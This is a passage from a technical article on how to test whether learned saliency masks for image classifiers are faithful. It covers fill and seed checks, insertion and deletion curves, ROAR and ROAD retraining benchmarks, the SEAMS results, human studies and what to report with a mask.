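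2. Change the fill. Apply the hardened mask with a replacement that the search never used. If a preservation mask loses the class on grey, as the spaniel's did, its pixels are sufficient only with the original fill. A deletion mask fails if random regions of the same size and shape lower the score just as much.
3. Change the seed and the starting mask. If the new masks land elsewhere, the image may contain alternative evidence or the search may be finding arbitrary patterns. Repeating the first two checks on each mask helps to tell these apart. Karimzadeh and colleagues started their outlines from nine places in an image and reached the same object each time.
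4. Search for an absent class with the same settings. A high score means that these settings let the search manufacture evidence, which makes the mask for the real class suspect too.
5. Randomize the weights and repeat the search. The mask fails if it hardly changes. It is safest to randomize every layer, since any layer that keeps its learned weights may still respond to the object.
6. Score the mask on another network that knows the same classes. The mask fails if that network does no better with the marked region than with a random region of the same shape. This is weaker evidence than the other checks, since two networks can use different parts of an image, and some adversarial patterns work on several networks.
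7. Edit the image by hand. Fong and Vedaldi did this with the spoon in the "chocolate sauce" picture. If painting out the marked object leaves the score unchanged, a user shouldn't claim that the network needs the object.

Researchers who compare methods on thousands of images can't edit them all by hand, so they use automatic scores. A mask can do well on any of these scores for reasons other than faithfulness, which is how well the mask reflects what the network uses.

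### Insertion and deletion curves

*RISE* (2018) introduced the insertion and deletion scores that I-GOS and many later methods report. Each score is the area under a curve of class probability. The deletion score should be small and the insertion score large.

The table gives invented curves for a mask on an object and for an adversarial speckle.

| Pixels removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
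|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, object | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Deletion, speckle | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Insertion, object | 0 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Insertion, speckle | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The speckle wins on deletion but loses on insertion, the same pattern as in the I-GOS experiments without a smoothness penalty.

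*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) nevertheless favors deletion, arguing that its edited images start close to the original, while insertion starts from a black image unlike any photograph. It also finds that sharper maps tend to score better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. A method can therefore lead on one score because of the resolution of its maps, which is a good reason to report both.

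These curves are also a problem for learned masks, because a nearly binary mask separates pixels into kept and removed but hardly ranks them within each group. Most of the curve therefore depends on tiny differences between mask values. The score at the point on the curve that matches the mask's area is easier to interpret than the area under the whole curve.

### Retraining the network with ROAR

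A steep deletion curve may only mean that the edited images look strange to the network. ROAR (remove and retrain), which *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, avoids this by training new networks on edited images:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top share, say 30%, with a constant value.
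3. Train a new network on the edited training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images.

A large fall in accuracy means the removed pixels contained information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining ones. The benchmark repeats the training five times for each method and each share of pixels. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that using integrated gradients to remove up to 70% of the pixels didn't lower accuracy, whereas extremal perturbation was among the most effective methods.

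Redundant evidence can make a correct explanation look wrong here too. If several features contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. A preservation mask that marks only one of two dogs would score badly for this reason.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one the user wants to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the result reflects the key features of the dataset more than a particular model. Suppose a network recognizes hockey pucks by the players around them. A faithful mask marks the players, but once they are removed, a new network can learn to recognize the puck itself. Accuracy then stays high, so the faithful mask gets a poor score.

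Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the opposite error is also possible. In a version of their example, each image has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the label is the colour of pixel 1. Half the networks rely on pixel 1 and half on pixel 2. A faithful map marks the pixel each network uses, so for the networks that rely on pixel 2, removing the marked pixel leaves the information about the label intact. If a map always marks pixel 1, removing the marked pixel always removes that information. This map gets the best possible ROAR score but contains no information about the networks.

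The shape of the removed region also matters. On photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues compared removing randomly scattered pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area, both chosen independently of the network.

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

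Lower accuracy counts as better, so the rectangle easily scores best. Blurring an existing heatmap has a similar effect, because it gathers the top pixels into larger patches. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although it can't add information about the network. Smooth learned masks may also score better than they should for this reason, as Zhang and colleagues suspected of extremal perturbation.

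### Hiding the shape of the mask with ROAD

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, a problem that *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already noted. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good mask removes the object but leaves a hole in the same place, so the new network can use the hole to tell which side the object was on. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR rates the mask as poor.

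Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how well masks alone predict an image's class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the on/off masks, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If the values of the direct neighbours add up to 2.0 and those of the diagonal ones to 2.4, the new value before noise is 2.0/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.53. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves for all their values together.

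This made the rankings of methods more consistent. When Rong and colleagues filled the holes with a constant, removing the most relevant pixels first gave a ranking that had no correlation with the one from removing the least relevant first (−0.01, with retraining). The new fill raised the correlation to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other, so ROAD skips the retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. The eight methods compared were all variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, so the comparison didn't test whether ROAD is fair to learned masks.

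Making the holes less visible doesn't remove the bias toward smooth shapes. Song and colleagues found that blurring the heatmap improved the average ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons. They recommend reporting each map's total variation next to its score. Some papers instead combine several tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD, insertion, deletion and overlap with objects, and treats their agreement as support for its method, but agreement is less convincing when the tests may share a bias.

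### The SEAMS benchmark

Trędowicz and colleagues used ROAD to compare their own method, SEAMS, with two other learned masks and several gradient-based methods. The table shows results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The first two columns give the average class probability when only the highest-ranked pixels are kept. The other columns give the area under the curve as pixels are removed, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked.

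| Method | Top 10% kept | Top 20% kept | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 80.2% | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4% | 70.7% | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0% | 75.3% | 83.1 | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8% | 67.5% | 76.2 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 26.0% | 53.4% | 71.3 | 23.2 |
| Extremal perturbation | 23.7% | 47.7% | 70.4 | 44.4 |

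SEAMS has a large lead when only 10% of the pixels remain, but ranks fourth when the most relevant pixels are removed first. (C-LRP, which the table omits, scored the same as LeGrad on that test.) The lower rank is expected of a preservation method, since removing one sufficient set of pixels can leave other evidence in place. iGOS++, which includes deletion in its search, does much better in the last column.

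Scores on the 10% test seem to depend on more than how well the search worked. On 100 of the images, SEAMS masks scored 79.6% after 50 steps but 73.1% after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels, but the test always keeps 10%. A mask that isolates a very small sufficient region can therefore score lower than one from a shorter search.

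The strongest reason for caution is a control that Trędowicz and colleagues ran on two smaller networks, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. As before, they kept 10% of the pixels and filled the rest with ROAD, but they also tried keeping randomly scattered pixels or a box in the centre. The table shows the average class probability over 100 images.

| Pixels kept | Scored on ViT-S/16 | Scored on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
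|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask for ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS mask for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Scattered at random | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Integrated gradients for ViT-S/16 | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| Box in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

Random pixels do far better than integrated gradients and not much worse than SEAMS on ViT-S/16. This is because the imputer fills in missing pixels by averaging between real ones. Random pixels are spread evenly, so every missing pixel is close to a real one and the averaging rebuilds a rough version of the whole photograph. A box leaves most of the image far from any real pixel, and the imputer fills that area with a featureless blur.

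Extremal masks are compact by design, so their 23.7% in the first table may partly reflect the large hole around them. Trędowicz and colleagues don't report the random control for ViT-B/16, so it is unclear how much of SEAMS's lead comes from the arrangement of its pixels. Shape can't explain everything, though, because removing a compact region should also do well in the last column, where extremal perturbation came only fifth.

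The test on a second network is better evidence for SEAMS. Masks for ViT-S/16 did almost as well on ConvNeXt-Tiny as on ViT-S/16 itself, and about ten points better than random pixels. An artifact that depended on the exact weights of ViT-S/16 would probably have lost most of its effect on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

But in the other direction, ViT-S/16 did slightly better with masks for ConvNeXt-Tiny than with its own. The difference is too small to matter, but the result suggests that these scores partly measure how much useful content a set of pixels contains for any network. They can't show that a mask has captured what is particular to one network. Placing another image's mask on each photograph would be a stricter control than random pixels, because it would keep the typical arrangement of the pixels and change only their location.

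### Why object outlines don't settle the matter

The pointing game and similar tests give high scores to masks that fall on the object a person has outlined. *RISE* argues that a test based on human judgement can't establish whether an explanation is the true cause of a network's decision, and *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists the use of human annotations as ground truth among its traps. A network may recognize a puck by the players, in which case the correct mask falls outside the puck's outline and scores poorly. A mask that covers a whole object can also score well when the network used only one small part of it.

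In Karimzadeh and colleagues' comparison of five methods on ImageNet photographs and the network DINO, extremal masks placed the largest share of their top-ranked pixels inside the object (62%) but had the lowest faithfulness score. The faithfulness scores were all close to zero, so their order may be due to chance, but good agreement with object outlines clearly didn't guarantee a good faithfulness score.

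Outlines are still useful for finding failures. A mask that marks empty sky is worth investigating, whether the cause is an artifact or a network that relies on the sky.

### Do masks help people judge a prediction?

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether explanations help people spot a classifier's mistakes. The 320 participants saw a photograph, ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw an explanation, such as an extremal perturbation heatmap, which combined masks of four sizes covering from 2.5% to 20% of the image.

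Two of the comparisons help isolate what a heatmap contributes. A salient-object detector highlights whatever stands out in a photograph, without using the classifier. The "similar examples" were the three training images of the predicted class closest to the photograph. The table shows people's average accuracy on a mix of correctly classified, misclassified and adversarially altered images.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
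|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences among the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant, so a map that depended on the classifier gave people no clear benefit. On dog breeds, extremal masks made people significantly less accurate than the confidence score alone. Nguyen and colleagues note that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. A mask that highlights a dog's head gives someone who can't tell two breeds apart no reason to reject the label, and it may make the label look better supported.

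People's accuracy also had almost no correlation with how well the extremal masks matched the objects' boxes. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07 across both datasets and three localization measures, including the pointing game.

The study tests usefulness for one task, and a perfectly faithful mask could still be useless for it. Knowing that a network used the dog's ears doesn't tell a beginner which breed has such ears. But in Shitole and colleagues' study, participants predicted the network's response to partly hidden images, which is closer to what masks measure, and single heatmaps didn't significantly help them either.

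### Planting a cue with a known location

None of these tests knows what the network really uses. A planted cue can supply the answer:

1. Add a small coloured square to the training photographs of one class, say "boat", and train a network on them.
2. Put the square on photographs of other things. If the network now predicts "boat", it relies on the square.
3. Learn masks for "boat" on these photographs, and count how often they mark the square.

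The second step matters because a network might not use a planted cue, as the State dataset for time series showed. Using photographs without boats matters too, because a preservation mask could correctly mark a real boat and leave out the square.

Fong and Vedaldi's test on adversarially altered images used similar logic, since the attack had planted the cause of the false label. De Cao and colleagues went further with a digit-counting task, in which they could work out which digits the network had to process. Such tests can rule out a bad method, but a bright square is easier to find than most real evidence. The square should also be large enough for the method to isolate. A square of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 0.8% of a 224 by 224 photograph, which is too little for TorchRay's default kernel.

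### What a mask costs

Trędowicz and colleagues timed several methods on ViT-B/16.

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.2 |
| SEAMS, 50 steps | 4.9 |
| iGOS++ | 21.7 |
| Extremal perturbation | 40.4 |
| SEAMS, 500 steps | 49.4 |

The SEAMS times cover three searches, and the program takes the median of their masks at each pixel. Other methods take from about 6 seconds for I-GOS to three minutes for a coordinate network, though on different hardware. Extremal perturbation takes longer when the user wants the smallest sufficient area. Testing six areas at 1,600 steps each takes 9,600 steps, or about 65 seconds at the speed in the table.

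The checks take longer than making the mask. Changing the fill or the network takes only a few extra runs, but new seeds, an absent class and randomized weights each need new searches. If one search takes 40 seconds, making the mask and checking it with four extra seeds takes seven searches, or almost five minutes. That is reasonable for one important prediction. For a large collection, the checks can be run on a random sample of images to see whether the settings are sound.

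### What to report with a mask

Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Readers can't tell whether two explanations conflict or answer different questions unless each comes with its assumptions. For a learned mask, that means stating:

- the network, the target score and its value on the original image
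- the objective, and whether the mask marks what to keep or what to remove
- the perturbation operator, and the target score on the replacement alone
- the limits on area and smoothness, with their weights or kernel width
- the starting mask, the number of steps and the rule for stopping
- the cut-off for hardening the mask, and the area measured afterwards
- the target score with the hardened mask on at least two fills, next to the score for random regions of the same size and shape
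- the number of seeds, how much the masks overlapped, and any that landed elsewhere
- the results for an absent class and for randomized weights, even if they come from a sample of other images
- how the author chose the images on display
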